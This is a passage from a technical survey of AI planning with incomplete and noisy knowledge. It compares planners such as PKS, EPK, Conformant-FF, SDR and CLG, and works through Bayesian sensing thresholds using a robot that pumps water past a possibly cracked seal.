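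The approximation is *sound*, meaning that whatever it counts as known is true in every possible world. But it is *incomplete*: it misses some conclusions that hold in all of them, because it can't reason by cases. Suppose the floor is wet, and the action *drain* opens the left drain if a switch points left and the right drain if it points right. Either drain will empty the floor, so a robot that doesn't know the switch's position can still work out, by considering both cases, that the floor will be dry. A robot using the three-valued approximation can't establish the condition for either case, so it records the floor's state as unknown.

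The approximation also loses the dependencies between facts. After *pump*, the exact belief state pairs the sound seal with a dry floor and the cracked seal with a wet one, while the three-valued description records both the seal and the floor only as unknown. The table shows whether, when the seal is sound, the robot knows that the floor is dry after each of several plans.

| Plan | With exact belief states | With three values |
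|---|---|---|
| replaceSeal, pump | yes | yes |
| checkSeal, pump | yes | yes |
| pump, checkFloor | yes | yes |
| pump, checkSeal | yes | no |

In the last plan, the robot finds that the seal is sound but no longer has any record linking the seal to the floor, so it has to check the floor as well. A robot that reasons with three values should therefore check, before it acts, whether the condition for a dangerous effect holds.

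Haslum and Jonsson study problems in which every fact is either known or independent of all the others, and every action keeps it that way. In these problems, three values describe the belief state exactly, and conformant planning is only PSPACE-complete. Actions with predictable, unconditional effects always meet this requirement, but *pump* doesn't, because whether it wets the floor depends on the seal. For short plans in other problems, the three-valued approximation can still reduce the complexity from Σ₂ᴾ to NP under certain conditions, but the planner may miss a plan that exists. Another approach is to translate the problem into classical planning, which works best if each part of the goal depends on only a few unknown facts.

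### Which way the mistakes go

Complete reasoning takes so much computation that a practical program will often miss valid conclusions, because it either uses an approximation or runs out of time. The result depends on what the program does when it can't find a proof.

Suppose the floor is dry, and the action *rinse* sends water through the left hose or the right hose, depending on a switch. Both hoses are split, so the floor gets wet either way. A robot that doesn't know the switch's position and reasons with three values (true, false and unknown) can't derive that the floor will get wet, although this is certain.

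- A robot with the goal K¬Leak needs a proof that the floor is dry. It has none, so it looks at the floor or reports that it can't guarantee success.
- A robot that uses negation as failure needs only the absence of a proof that the floor is wet. It therefore declares success while standing in the water.

*Drain* has the opposite effect on the floor, and the mistake is much less serious. The floor is certain to be dry, but the three-valued robot can't prove it, so with the goal K¬Leak it makes an unnecessary check or rejects a plan that would have worked. With negation as failure, the robot correctly reports that there is no leak, but it would report the same after *rinse*.

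A time limit has the same effect. If the program stops before it finishes reasoning, the first robot still lacks the proof it needs, but the second treats the unfinished search as evidence that there is no leak. The second robot's report is therefore least reliable in complicated problems, where it is most likely to miss a way for the leak to happen. The goal ¬KLeak has the same weakness if the robot takes its failure to derive a leak as proof that it doesn't know of one.

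Incomplete reasoning is safe in this sense only if the reasoning is sound and the goal and the tests in the plan are *positive*. Soundness rules out filling gaps in the record with the closed-world assumption. Positive, in Lang and Zanuttini's terminology, means that no negation stands directly in front of K. For example, "if K(not Cracked) then pump" is positive, so a missed conclusion can only stop the robot from pumping. With "if not K(Cracked) then pump", a missed conclusion can make the robot pump with a cracked seal.

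Giving up can also do harm. If the pump keeps a cellar from flooding, a robot that leaves it off because it has no guaranteed plan may cause more damage than a leaking seal would. But the robot at least reports that it has no such plan, so somebody else can decide what to do.

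## Planners that handle knowledge goals, and how they perform

A planner with the goal K¬Leak has to keep track of what the robot knows and update that record for every action it considers. Some planners store the things the robot knows directly. Others store the set of possible states in a compressed form and search through such sets. One can also rewrite the problem so that "the robot knows that there is no leak" becomes an ordinary fact, and run a classical planner on it.

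The timings below date from 2015 or earlier, so they don't show how fast a planner would be today. They are still useful for seeing which problems each method can handle.

### Storing knowledge directly: PKS

PKS stands for Planning with Knowledge and Sensing. Its designers, Petrick and Bacchus, in *A Knowledge-Based Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information and Sensing*, argue that a planner can use only what it knows and how its knowledge will change, so it should represent those things and leave out the possible states of the world. They replace the single database of STRIPS with four:

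- **Kf** holds facts that the robot knows to be true or knows to be false. A missing fact is unknown.
- **Kw** holds facts whose truth value the robot will know by that point in the plan, although the planner can't yet say which value it will be.
- **Kv** does the same for values, such as the size of a file.
- **Kx** holds groups of facts of which the robot knows that exactly one is true.

A later version, which Petrick (2011), in *An Extension of Knowledge-Level Planning to Interval-Valued Functions*, describes, has a fifth database for local closed-world information.

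Each action is a list of changes to these databases. For the pump, the designer could write:

| Action | Changes |
|---|---|
| pump | add pumped to Kf; if the robot doesn't know ¬cracked, delete ¬leak from Kf; if it knows cracked, add leak to Kf |
| checkSeal | add cracked to Kw |
| checkFloor | add leak to Kw |
| mop | add ¬leak to Kf |
| replaceSeal | add ¬cracked to Kf |

At the start, Kf contains ¬leak and ¬pumped. The goal is two queries, K(pumped) and K(¬leak). Kf does not contain ¬cracked, so *pump* deletes ¬leak and the one-step plan fails. After *checkSeal*, Kw contains cracked, so PKS can split the plan into two branches, adding ¬cracked to Kf in one and cracked in the other. In the first branch, *pump* leaves ¬leak in Kf. In the second, the plan needs *replaceSeal* before *pump*. PKS can branch only on facts that the robot will know by then, so the robot can always tell which branch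 to take.

PKS deletes ¬leak if the robot doesn't know the seal is sound. This rule serves the same purpose as conditional inertia in the language 𝒦. PKS's reasoning is sound but incomplete, so it may overlook a proof that the seal is sound and miss a good plan, but this can't make it wrongly record that the floor is dry. The user can still defeat this safeguard by choosing the goal ¬K(leak), which PKS also accepts and which requires only that the robot not know of a leak.

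The original PKS missed some obvious conclusions. After *pump* and *checkFloor*, it could work out that the robot would know whether the floor was wet, but nothing about the seal. Petrick and Bacchus, in *Extending the Knowledge-Based Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information and Sensing*, discuss the same problem with a bottle of liquid that may be poisonous. Someone pours a little on a healthy lawn and then looks at the lawn. Their remedy is *postdiction*, which means reasoning backwards from a later observation to an earlier fact. PKS follows each branch of the plan separately:

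- If the floor is wet, something wet it, because it was dry at the start. Checking can't have done so, which leaves pumping. Pumping wets the floor only if the seal is cracked, so the seal is cracked.
- If the floor is dry, pumping didn't wet it, so the seal is sound.

Either way, the robot will know the state of the seal, and PKS can establish this before the robot acts. The extra reasoning takes little time. For a plan with n branches and a maximum depth of d, the number of tests grows at most in proportion to n × d².

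PKS gains this speed by limiting the kinds of partial knowledge it can represent. It can record that exactly one of two seals is cracked, but not that at least one is, so it can't plan from that starting point. Petrick and Bacchus also don't allow an action to have two conditional effects on the same fact. If a pump had two seals and either could cause a leak, a wet floor would prove only that at least one seal was cracked, which PKS can't record.

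PKS can, however, plan with values that are still unknown at planning time. In Moore's example, the combination of a safe is written on a piece of paper, and the plan is to read the combination and then dial whatever it is. PKS produces this two-step plan by adding the combination to Kv after the first step. A planner limited to true-or-false facts can't express "whatever it is". Petrick extends the idea to ranges of numbers. If a distance could be any whole number from 1 to 100, a list of possible states needs 100 entries, but PKS can store just the two endpoints. When the robot checks whether a whole number from 3 to 10 is greater than 5, the plan branches into a range from 3 to 5 and a range from 6 to 10.

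### Searching through belief states

A planner that stores complete belief states avoids the gaps in PKS's reasoning. It treats each belief state as a node in a graph and searches for a plan that leads from the initial node to nodes where the goal is true in every possible state.

An ordinary action leads from one node to one other, while a sensing action usually leads to two, one for each result, and the plan must succeed from both. The planner therefore marks a node as solved if some ordinary action leads to a solved node, or if some sensing action leads only to solved nodes. This is called *AND/OR search* because any one action can solve a node (OR), but every result of a sensing action must lead to a solved node (AND). In EPK, Wan and colleagues use a version of this search that they took from an earlier contingent planner by To, Son and Pontelli.

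For the goal "Pumped and K¬Leak", the search might proceed like this:

1. The initial node contains the sound world and the cracked world. *pump* leads to a node with one dry floor and one wet floor, which doesn't satisfy the goal.
2. *checkSeal* leads to two nodes, one containing only the sound world and the other only the cracked world.
3. From the sound world, *pump* reaches the goal, so the planner marks that node as solved.
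4. From the cracked world, *replaceSeal* leads to the sound world, which is already solved. The planner marks the cracked world as solved too.
5. Both results of *checkSeal* are now solved, so the initial node is solved.

If the planner had tried *replaceSeal* first, the two worlds would have become identical, and it would have found the shorter plan without a check.

Storing the nodes is the difficult part when there are many possible states. MBP, a planner by Bertoli, Cimatti and colleagues, uses *binary decision diagrams*, which branch on one fact at a time and store identical parts only once. To, Son and Pontelli instead write a belief state as a list of alternatives. At the start of the pump problem, the single entry "no leak and not pumped" is enough because it covers both a cracked seal and a sound one. Before *pump*, the planner has to split the entry into these two cases, since pumping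 affects them differently.

Hoffmann and Brafman's Conformant-FF and Contingent-FF don't store the later belief states at all. They keep a logical formula that describes the initial situation and everything the robot has done, with a separate copy of each fact for each moment. After *pump*, the formula includes:

Leak₁ ≡ Cracked₀ ∨ Leak₀

To find out whether the robot knows that the floor is dry, the planner adds Leak₁ to the formula and uses a SAT solver to check whether the result is consistent. It is consistent because the seal may have been cracked, so the robot doesn't know that the floor is dry.

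Brafman and Shani (2014), in *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*, use regression to answer such questions, so their planner, SDR, needs only the part of the history that matters for each question. They ran SDR with this method and with the formula from Conformant-FF, keeping everything else the same. On a file-search problem, regression reduced the time from 428 seconds to 10. On one navigation problem, the formula took 109 seconds and regression took 156, but regression was faster on the other 16 problems they report. They also cite To's conclusion that different problems need different ways of storing belief states.

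Wan and colleagues compared EPK with PKS. EPK stores sets of complete belief states because it also handles cases in which the planner is unsure what the agent knows. Both programs had 20 minutes per problem. The table gives times in seconds. Breadth-first search tries all short plans before longer ones, while depth-first search follows one line of actions as far as it can.

| Problem | EPK, breadth-first | EPK, depth-first | PKS, breadth-first | PKS, depth-first |
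|---|---|---|---|---|
| bomb in the toilet, 50 packages | failed | 1.203 | failed | 0.009 |
| file search (unix-2) | 0.104 | 0.199 | 0.026 | 0.212 |
| finding open doors (doors-5) | 5.495 | 0.346 | 67.386 | failed |
| pushing objects (push-3-2) | 1.889 | failed | 2.354 | failed |
| disposing of objects (dispose-3-1) | 0.166 | 15.170 | 0.868 | 8.537 |

PKS was more than a hundred times as fast as EPK on the bomb problem, which needs a long plan but very little reasoning. EPK did better on the doors. But the choice between breadth-first and depth-first search often mattered more than the choice of planner, so the table is weak evidence about the two ways of storing knowledge. Depth-first search can also return needlessly long plans. On the last problem, PKS found one more than 1,000 steps deep when four steps were enough.

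### Turning knowledge into ordinary facts

*Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (Palacios and Geffner, 2014) translates conformant planning problems into classical ones, so that classical planners, which have improved over decades, can solve them. The translation replaces each fact L with two new facts, KL ("the agent knows that L is true") and K¬L ("the agent knows that L is false"). The agent may be unsure whether the seal is sound, but there is no uncertainty about whether it knows that the seal is sound, so the new problem has a single, completely known initial state.

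In their simplest translation, K₀, every effect of the form "if C, then L" becomes two rules:

- **Support:** if KC, then KL. An agent that knows the condition is true also knows the effect.
- **Cancellation:** if not K¬C, then not K¬L. Unless the agent knows that the condition is false, it can no longer know that the effect is absent.

Pumping causes a leak if the seal is cracked, so the cancellation rule for *pump* removes K¬Leak unless K¬Cracked is true. PKS needed the same rule. The next table tracks the new facts through two plans.

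| | K¬Cracked | K¬Leak | KPumped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | false | true | false |
| After pump | false | false | true |
| After replaceSeal | true | true | false |
| After replaceSeal, pump | true | true | true |

A classical planner with the goal "KPumped and K¬Leak" rejects the one-step plan *pump* and finds *replaceSeal* followed by *pump*. It still uses the closed-world assumption, but only for facts about what the robot knows, where the assumption is harmless.

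Every plan that the planner finds with K₀ is a valid conformant plan, but K₀ misses some plans because it can't reason by cases. Palacios and Geffner prove that it finds exactly the plans that are conformant under Son and Baral's three-valued approximation. For example, neither method can establish that the floor will be dry when a switch in an unknown position determines which of two drains opens.

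The remedy is to add facts of the form KL/t, meaning "the agent knows that if t was true at the start, L is true now". The assumption t is called a *tag*. In the drains example, the planner uses one tag for each of the switch's two positions. It also uses a *merge* action, which adds K¬Leak once ¬Leak follows under both tags.

| | K¬Leak/Left | K¬Leak/Right | K¬Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | false | false | false |
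| After drain | true | true | false |
| After merge | true | true | true |

The merge exists only in the planner's calculation. When the planner has finished, it deletes the merge and gives the robot the plan *drain*.

### Width: how many cases the planner must distinguish

A planner could use one tag for every possible initial state. The resulting translation is *complete*, meaning every conformant plan for the original problem corresponds to a plan for the translated one. But 20 independent unknown facts would require about a million tags. Palacios and Geffner show that far fewer tags are often enough, and they use a problem's *width* to measure how many it needs.

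The width of a goal or precondition L depends on the statements that describe what is uncertain at the start, such as "the switch points left or right". A statement is relevant to L if every part of it can influence L through the conditional effects of actions. The width of L is the smallest number of relevant statements (or simple "true or false" statements about the same facts) that can be chosen so that picking one alternative from each always settles all the relevant statements, whichever alternatives are picked. The width of the problem is the largest width of any goal or precondition.

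Some examples:

- The drains have width 1, because the planner has to consider only the alternatives for one switch.
- If two independent switches together decided which of four drains opened, the width would be 2, and the planner would need four tags for the combinations.
- Suppose at least one of m valves is open, and the robot can drain the floor through any open valve by trying it. There are 2ᵐ − 1 possible initial states, but the width is still 1. The planner needs one tag per valve, because a plan that works when only one valve is open also works when several are.
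- The pump problem without sensing has width 0. A cracked seal can cause a leak, but no action makes use of a crack to keep the floor dry. The statement "the seal is cracked or sound" therefore drops out, because only its second half can help with the goal ¬Leak. K₀ is enough to find every conformant plan.

Preconditions don't spread uncertainty in this way, since the agent must know that they are true before it acts.

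For any fixed i, the size of the translation Kᵢ grows only polynomially with the problem, and the translation is complete if the problem's width is at most i. Of the 15 benchmark domains that Palacios and Geffner list, ten have width 1, including the bomb in the toilet. In others, the width grows with the problem. For example, the width is m when a robot has to collect m objects from unknown places with a gripper that holds one object.

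A planner can sometimes solve a problem of large width with a small translation, because it needs only one plan, not all of them. This can depend on how the designer describes the problem. One benchmark asks for a fixed sequence of comparisons and swaps that will sort any list of numbers. K₁ finds no solution with the usual description. When Palacios and Geffner described the task using facts about which entries are smaller than others, even K₀ solved it for lists of up to 20 entries. Conformant-FF and POND, another belief-state planner, solved this version only for lists of up to three.

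They also ran the classical planner FF on the complete translation with one tag per initial state. The table compares it with POND and Conformant-FF, which had both entered the 2006 International Planning Competition.

| Problem | Possible initial states | Translation with FF | POND | Conformant-FF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach the centre of a grid from an unknown corner (size 16) | 4 | 0.2 s | 1,131 s | 13.1 s |
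| the same, size 116 | 4 | 581 s | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |
| open a safe with 100 possible combinations | 100 | 6 s | out of memory | 1,252 s |
| bomb in the toilet, 20 packages | about 1 million | out of memory | 4,139 s | under 0.1 s |
| deliver packages from unknown locations | about 59,000 | over 2 hours | over 2 hours | 4.7 s |

The translation works well on the grid, where there are only four initial states to track. The agent has no sensors, but a move into a wall leaves it where it is, so it can move left and down until it must be in the bottom-left corner, wherever it started. It then knows its position and can walk to the centre. The hard part is finding the sequence of moves, which a good classical planner helps with. With a million initial states, the translation itself is too big. The width-based translations address that weakness, and T₀, a planner that uses them, was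 the best in the conformant part of the 2006 competition.

### Guessing what a check will show

The translation doesn't work for sensing actions, because a classical planner needs the result of every action in advance and the result of *checkSeal* is unknown until it is run. Brafman and Shani describe three planners that assume a result, start acting, and replan if the assumption was wrong.

CLG, by Albore, Palacios and Geffner, plans optimistically. If an action requires a sound seal, the plan can include that action once the robot has checked the seal, on the assumption that the check will find it sound. K-Planner, by Bonet and Geffner, turns a check into several actions, one for each result, and lets the classical planner choose whichever one suits the plan. The chosen results may contradict one another, because there may be no initial state that would produce them all. SDR ("Sample, Determinize,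 Replan") picks one possible initial state and assumes that every check will give the result that state would produce.

SDR doesn't simply plan as if the sampled state were real, which would bring back the closed-world planner's mistake. The goal in the translated problem is still K¬Leak, and the planner must reach it by eliminating or repairing the other possible states. Suppose SDR samples the sound world:

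1. *pump* alone gives no knowledge of the floor, because the cracked world is still possible.
2. *checkSeal* will report "sound", since that is what it would report in the sampled world. This eliminates the cracked world.
3. *pump* now leaves K¬Leak true, so the plan is *checkSeal*, *pump*.
4. The robot performs *checkSeal*. If the seal really is sound, it goes on to pump.
5. If the seal turns out to be cracked, SDR discards the sound world and makes a new plan, *replaceSeal*, *pump*.

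SDR usually tracks only a few possible states, often two, to keep the translated problem small. It uses regression to check each precondition against all the possible states before the robot acts, and the goal before the robot stops.

### Planning the whole tree or only the next steps

PKS, EPK and MBP are *offline* planners. They build the whole branching plan before the robot moves, so they can confirm that every branch achieves the goal. SDR and K-Planner are *online* planners, which work out only what to do next and replan when they learn something unexpected. CLG can run either way. An online planner saves a great deal of work because it doesn't prepare a branch for every possible result.

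The standard test is a game called Wumpus. An agent crosses a grid from the bottom-left corner to the top-right. Monsters hide in some of the squares next to the diagonal, and larger versions also have pits. The agent can't see a monster, but it can smell one from any adjacent square, and it can feel a breeze near a pit. It may enter a square only if it knows the square is safe.

In the smallest version, one monster is either in column 2, row 3 or in column 3, row 2. The agent learns nothing by smelling from column 2, row 2, because that square is next to both places and smells either way. Column 1, row 3 is next to only the first of them. If the agent smells a monster from there, it knows column 3, row 2 is safe, and otherwise it knows column 2, row 3 is safe.

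Brafman and Shani ran the planners online. Each cell gives the number of steps and the total time, averaged over 25 runs for each size. SDR-Obs is a version of SDR that performs any available check whose result is still unknown, as long as the check changes nothing.

| Grid | CLG | SDR | SDR-Obs | K-Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 24 steps, 2 s | 27 steps, 10 s | 35 steps, 7 s | 36 steps, 2 s |
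| 10 × 10 | 40 steps, 36 s | 45 steps, 102 s | 71 steps, 66 s | 91 steps, 5 s |
| 15 × 15 | 101 steps, 331 s | 61 steps, 465 s | 120 steps, 324 s | 108 steps, 7 s |
| 20 × 20 | 155 steps, 1,432 s | 80 steps, 1,296 s | 173 steps, 773 s | 152 steps, 16 s |

K-Planner was far faster than the others on large grids because it exploits the fact that the game's monsters and pits never move. It can't handle problems in which the hidden facts change. It also assumes that observations arrive automatically when the agent enters a square, so its step counts are not strictly comparable with the others. Because SDR-Obs looks at everything, it spent less time planning than SDR but took about twice as many steps on the largest grid.

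On other problems, SDR solved larger versions than CLG could. In one, the agent has to find the unlocked door in each of a series of walls. CLG took 331 seconds on the grid of size 13 and failed at sizes 15 and 17, while SDR-Obs solved size 17 in 417 seconds. CLG also failed on the larger versions of a problem in which a robot doesn't know its location.

### What online planners stop guaranteeing

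An online planner can reach a state from which it can't achieve its goal. Suppose the robot has a spare seal but no mop, and SDR samples the world where the seal is sound. Then *pump*, *checkFloor* looks as good as *replaceSeal*, *pump*. Both have two steps, and in the sampled world the check will show a dry floor and rule out a cracked seal. If SDR chooses the first plan and the seal is cracked, the robot floods the floor and can't dry it. An offline planner would reject that plan because it fails in one of the two worlds.

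SDR stops with success only if the goal is true in every state that is still possible, so here it would report failure. Online planning therefore still requires the robot to know the outcome, but doesn't guarantee that it will reach a good one.

Brafman and Shani show this by changing the Wumpus game. In the standard version, a square must be safe before the agent can enter it, and their translation requires the agent to know that every precondition holds before it acts, so the agent can't die. When they removed the safety precondition and let an agent that entered an unsafe square die, all three versions of SDR they tried failed on every grid. The path was safe in the sampled state, so SDR didn't check it. CLG solved all three grid sizes, taking under a second on the 4 × 4 grid and 183 seconds on the 16 × 16 grid, because it represents the whole belief state and could detect that the agent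 would die in some of the possible states.

A designer who uses a planner like SDR should therefore make the absence of a danger a precondition wherever possible. If ¬Cracked is a precondition of *pump*, the robot can't pump until SDR has established that the seal isn't cracked.

In another variant, an agent that enters an unsafe square has to return to the start. Here the results were reversed, with CLG failing on every grid and the basic version of SDR solving the 16 × 16 grid in 179 seconds. However, basic SDR always sent the agent into squares that might be unsafe, without comparing the effort of checking them first with the risk of having to start again.

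Brafman and Shani also prove that an online planner of this kind is sure to succeed if three conditions hold. SDR must track all the possible initial states instead of a sample, and the classical planner must find a plan whenever there is one. Whatever the robot has done so far and whatever the real state is, some sequence of actions must still lead to the robot knowing that the goal is true. Under these conditions, each plan that fails eliminates at least one possible initial state, so SDR replans at most as many times as there are possible initial states.

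It isn't enough that the robot can always make the goal true, because it may never know when the goal is true. The counterexample has the same structure as Thielscher's Blindie, which is always at most one button press from an open door but never knows when the door is open.

The authors acknowledge that their evidence is limited. Most of the standard problems have no dead ends and few conditional effects, and SDR's success with only two tracked states suggests that those problems don't depend much on which initial state is real. The pump problem does depend on the initial state, because the pump's main danger is a conditional effect. Good results on the standard problems are therefore a poor guide to how an online planner would do with a pump that can cause lasting damage.

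### More than one agent

Most of these planners handle one agent's knowledge of the world. If the robot must ensure that the operator knows the floor is dry, the planner also has to represent what one agent knows about another. Wan and colleagues cite two 2015 papers, one by Kominis and Geffner and the other by Muise, Belle and colleagues, that show how to solve restricted versions of such problems with classical planners. The general problem is undecidable, so a planner that always gives an answer has to restrict it in some way.

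## Sensors that err and checks that cost

The planners in the previous section all assume that their sensors are correct. If *checkFloor* reports a dry floor, they discard every possible state in which the floor is wet. Suppose instead that the sensor reports "dry" with probability 0.95 on a dry floor and with probability 0.10 on a wet one. A "dry" report can then occur in either state and rules out neither, so the robot can't achieve K¬Leak with this sensor, however often it checks.

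The robot cannot get K¬Leak from this sensor because the sensor sometimes misses leaks. If it sometimes gave false alarms but never missed water, a single "dry" report would still rule out the wet world. The robot can still get K¬Leak without looking if it replaces the seal before it pumps and the replacement never fails. Otherwise, the designer has to settle for a sufficiently high degree of belief that there is no leak.

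### How many times to look

Suppose the chance of a leak after pumping is 0.10. The robot looks and gets a "dry" report, which can happen in two ways:

- There is a leak and the sensor misses it: 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010.
- The floor is dry and the sensor is right: 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855.

By Bayes' rule, the chance of a leak is now 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.855), or about 0.0116. If the errors are independent, each further "dry" report multiplies the odds of a leak by 0.10/0.95. The chance falls to about 0.0012 after two reports and 0.0001 after three.

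If the goal is a belief of at least 0.999 that there is no leak, two "dry" reports fall narrowly short and three are enough. No number of "dry" reports gives certainty, because each one reduces the odds of a leak but never to zero. Even on a dry floor, the robot gets three "dry" reports in a row only 86% of the time, and one "wet" report multiplies the odds of a leak by 18.

The robot must also count every report. On a wet floor, one report in ten is "dry", so a robot that ignored the "wet" ones would collect its three "dry" reports after about 30 looks. If it counts them all, it can keep looking until it reaches the threshold, and at most one in a thousand of the runs that reach the threshold will have a leak, as long as the probabilities are right.

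### When the errors have a common cause

Now suppose there is a 2% chance that the sensor is stuck and always reports "dry". Suppose also that a working sensor is slightly better at detecting leaks than before, so that the first report is exactly as reliable. The table gives the chance of a leak after an unbroken run of "dry" reports.

| "Dry" reports | Independent errors | Sensor may be stuck |
|---|---|---|
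| 1 | 0.0116 | 0.0116 |
| 2 | 0.0012 | 0.0033 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0027 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 0.0037 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.081 |

With this sensor, an unbroken run of "dry" reports never reaches the threshold, and after the third report the chance of a leak starts to rise again. A working sensor gives a false alarm about once in 20 looks at a dry floor, so a hundred "dry" reports in a row suggest that the sensor is stuck, in which case they provide no information about the floor. Nine "dry" reports and one "wet" are much better evidence of a dry floor than ten "dry" ones, because the "wet" report shows that the sensor is not stuck.

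A robot that wrongly assumes the sensor's errors are independent stops after three reports, when the chance of a leak is about twenty times what it calculates. It would do better to test the sensor in a bucket of water, or to use a second sensor that fails for different reasons.

### Degrees of belief in the situation calculus

In *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (2018, the current version of a 1999 paper), Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque add such calculations to Scherl and Levesque's theory. They separate what the agent chooses to do from what happens. The robot can choose to check the floor, but it can't choose which of two actions the check may produce, *readDry* or *readWet*. With an unreliable motor, it may not even know which action occurred. For example, if it tries to move 3 units, it can't distinguish a move of 2.8 from one of 3.2.

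Each accessible situation s′ has a weight, p(s′, s), and each action has a likelihood, ℓ(a, s). When action a occurs in situation s, the weights change as follows:

p(do(a′, s′), do(a, s)) = p(s′, s) × ℓ(a′, s′)

Here a′ is any action that is possible in s′ and that the agent can't distinguish from a. All other situations get weight zero. The degree of belief in φ, written Bel(φ, s), is the total weight of the accessible situations where φ is true divided by the total weight of all accessible situations. In the pump example, the weights after one "dry" report are 0.010 and 0.855. Bacchus and colleagues show that the resulting degrees of belief agree with Bayes' rule whenever sensing doesn't change the world and the reading depends only on the true value.

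The theory also keeps K, and what the agent knows can differ from what it believes to a high degree. Suppose a sensor's error is at most 2 units and its readings range from 2.8 to 3.1. The agent then knows that the true value is between 1.1 and 4.8. Further readings of 3 don't narrow that range, but they do strengthen the agent's belief in values near 3.

An agent can believe something completely without knowing it. In another example, a robot thinks it is probably at position 10 but may be at 8, 9, 11 or 12. Its sensor reads 11, and the likelihoods allow an error of at most one unit, so its belief in position 9 drops to zero. But if the sensing action's precondition permits errors of up to two units, position 9 is still accessible, and the robot doesn't *know* that it is somewhere else.

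Acting can also make an agent less certain. At one point in their example, the robot's belief in its most likely position is 0.62, and one imprecise move reduces its highest belief in any position to 0.40. If the goal is a threshold of belief, the robot must therefore meet it at the end of the plan, after any such moves.

The likelihood of a reading can depend on other facts, including earlier readings, so a designer can add a fluent for whether the sensor is stuck. The robot then revises its beliefs about the sensor and the floor together. The original theory covers only discrete values, but Belle and Levesque later removed this limit in *Reasoning about Continuous Uncertainty in the Situation Calculus*.

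### Ranks instead of probabilities

Designers often don't have reliable error rates. Claßen and Delgrande's *An Account of Intensional and Extensional Actions, and its Application to Belief* instead gives each accessible situation a whole number, its *plausibility rank*. More plausible situations have lower ranks, and the agent believes whatever is true in all the situations of the lowest rank.

Their example is a sensor that detects whether a light is on. A situation's rank goes up by 1 for each report that is false in that situation and doesn't change for correct reports. The agent starts with no opinion about the light and gets the reports "off", "on" and "on".

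| Latest report | Lowest rank with light on | Lowest rank with light off | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | undecided |
| "off" | 1 | 0 | off |
| "on" | 1 | 1 | undecided |
| "on" | 1 | 2 | on |

At the end, the agent believes that the light is on and that the first report was wrong, because this explanation requires only one error.

Belief of this kind is a weak substitute for K¬X. If the designer gives a sound seal rank 0 and a cracked seal rank 1, the robot can pump without looking and still believe there is no leak. The designer can prevent this by requiring a margin, for example that every situation with a leak rank at least 3 above the most plausible one without a leak. The robot then needs two "dry" reports as well as its initial assumption.

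Claßen and Delgrande also point out that many earlier theories, including Scherl and Levesque's and the probabilistic one, can give an agent knowledge it has no evidence for. Suppose a robot arm can pick up an iron object only if its electromagnet is on, and the robot can't observe the magnet. In those theories, a robot that tries to pick up the object immediately concludes that the magnet was on, because only situations in which the action was possible remain accessible. Claßen and Delgrande fix this by giving an action no effect when its precondition is false.

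*Sensor Fusion in the Epistemic Situation Calculus* (Schwering, Niemueller and colleagues, 2015) handles conflicting sensor reports without error rates or ranks. A robot looks at a table from several sides, and the views conflict because a coffee pot hides the sugar from one side and a mug looks like a cup when its handle is out of sight. Under Scherl and Levesque's axiom, contradictory reports would leave no accessible situations. The robot instead stores each report without believing it, and a later *fusion* action combines the reports by a rule that the designer chooses, such as averaging the last two distances.

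Once the robot has seen enough, it can perform an action called *close*, after which it believes that the table holds only the objects it has found. It can withdraw this assumption if another object turns up later. But if nothing restricts *close*, a robot whose goal is to know that there is no sugar on the table can perform it without looking at the table. *Close* should therefore have the precondition that the robot has taken enough views of the table.

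### Planning to reach a threshold

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, in *Pre-image backchaining in belief space for mobile manipulation*, use goals such as "with probability greater than 0.95, the cup is in the cupboard". Their planner uses regression to calculate how confident the robot must be before each observation to reach the required confidence after it.

For the pump, the robot needs a belief of 0.991 before a "dry" report to reach 0.999 after it. To reach 0.999 after two "dry" reports, it needs to start at 0.917, and after three, at 0.538. It starts at 0.90, so two looks are too few but three are enough.

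This plan assumes that every report will be "dry". The planner treats any other result as a failed attempt that changes nothing. If an action costs c and gives the desired result with probability p, the planner counts its cost as c/p. This estimate is too low for the floor sensor, because a "wet" report on the first look raises the chance of a leak from 0.10 to 0.67. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez handle this during execution, when the robot updates its beliefs after every observation and replans if the old plan no longer fits.

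The requirement was simpler on a real robot. Before picking up a box, the robot needed three good visual detections of it since last moving its base. In one run, the robot found a soup can in the way, moved the can and had to locate the box again. It got one detection automatically after moving into position, so it looked only twice more.

They also simulated a robot that could locate an object with an imprecise camera or by touch, when it tried to grasp the object. When it could use both, it needed 4.93 actions on average, compared with 6.80 using touch alone and an estimated 73 using the camera alone. They describe these results as preliminary. Using both takes fewer actions because a rough look makes the first grasp much more likely to touch the object.

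### Whether a check is worth its price

A robot that doesn't know a value can sometimes assume a likely one instead of sensing it. Krebsbach, Olawsky and Gini, in *Sensing and Deferral in Planning*, tested this with a simulated robot that had to bolt three toolboxes shut. It needed a wrench to fit each bolt but might not know the bolt sizes. If it sensed them as it went along, it could bolt a box shut and then discover that the wrench it needed next was inside, which counted as a failure.

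With the best strategy found, the robot succeeded in 37% of problems when it had to sense all three sizes and 67% when it had to sense two. Even with a perfect sensor, the robot therefore does better to assume one size and sense the other two if the assumption is right at least 55% of the time (0.37/0.67). But an assumption isn't knowledge, so a robot that must know all three sizes can't assume one of them, even when it would succeed more often that way.

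Krebsbach and colleagues also calculate the expected cost of strategies that fall back on sensing, or on a human, if an assumption proves wrong. Decision theory applies the same idea to each check through the *value of information*, which is how much the agent expects to save by being able to act on the result. The agent should skip any check that costs more than that.

Suppose the pump robot has pumped once. A look costs 1, mopping costs 6 and always dries the floor, and leaving a leak costs 100. Without looking, the robot should mop, because leaving the floor alone has an expected cost of 0.10 × 100 = 10, which is more than 6. If it looks once and mops only after a "wet" report, the expected cost falls to 2.81. After one "dry" report, a second look would save only 0.68 on average, which is less than the look costs, so the robot should stop looking.

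| Rule | What the robot does | Expected cost | Chance of leaving a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| K¬Leak | always mops | 6.00 | 0 |
| belief of at least 0.999 | looks up to three times; mops at the first "wet" report | 4.06 | 0.0001 |
| lowest expected cost | looks once; mops if the report is "wet" | 2.81 | 0.01 |

The third look has no value by itself in this example, even if it is free, because a "wet" report after two "dry" ones would raise the chance of a leak only to about 0.02, and the robot would still leave the floor alone.

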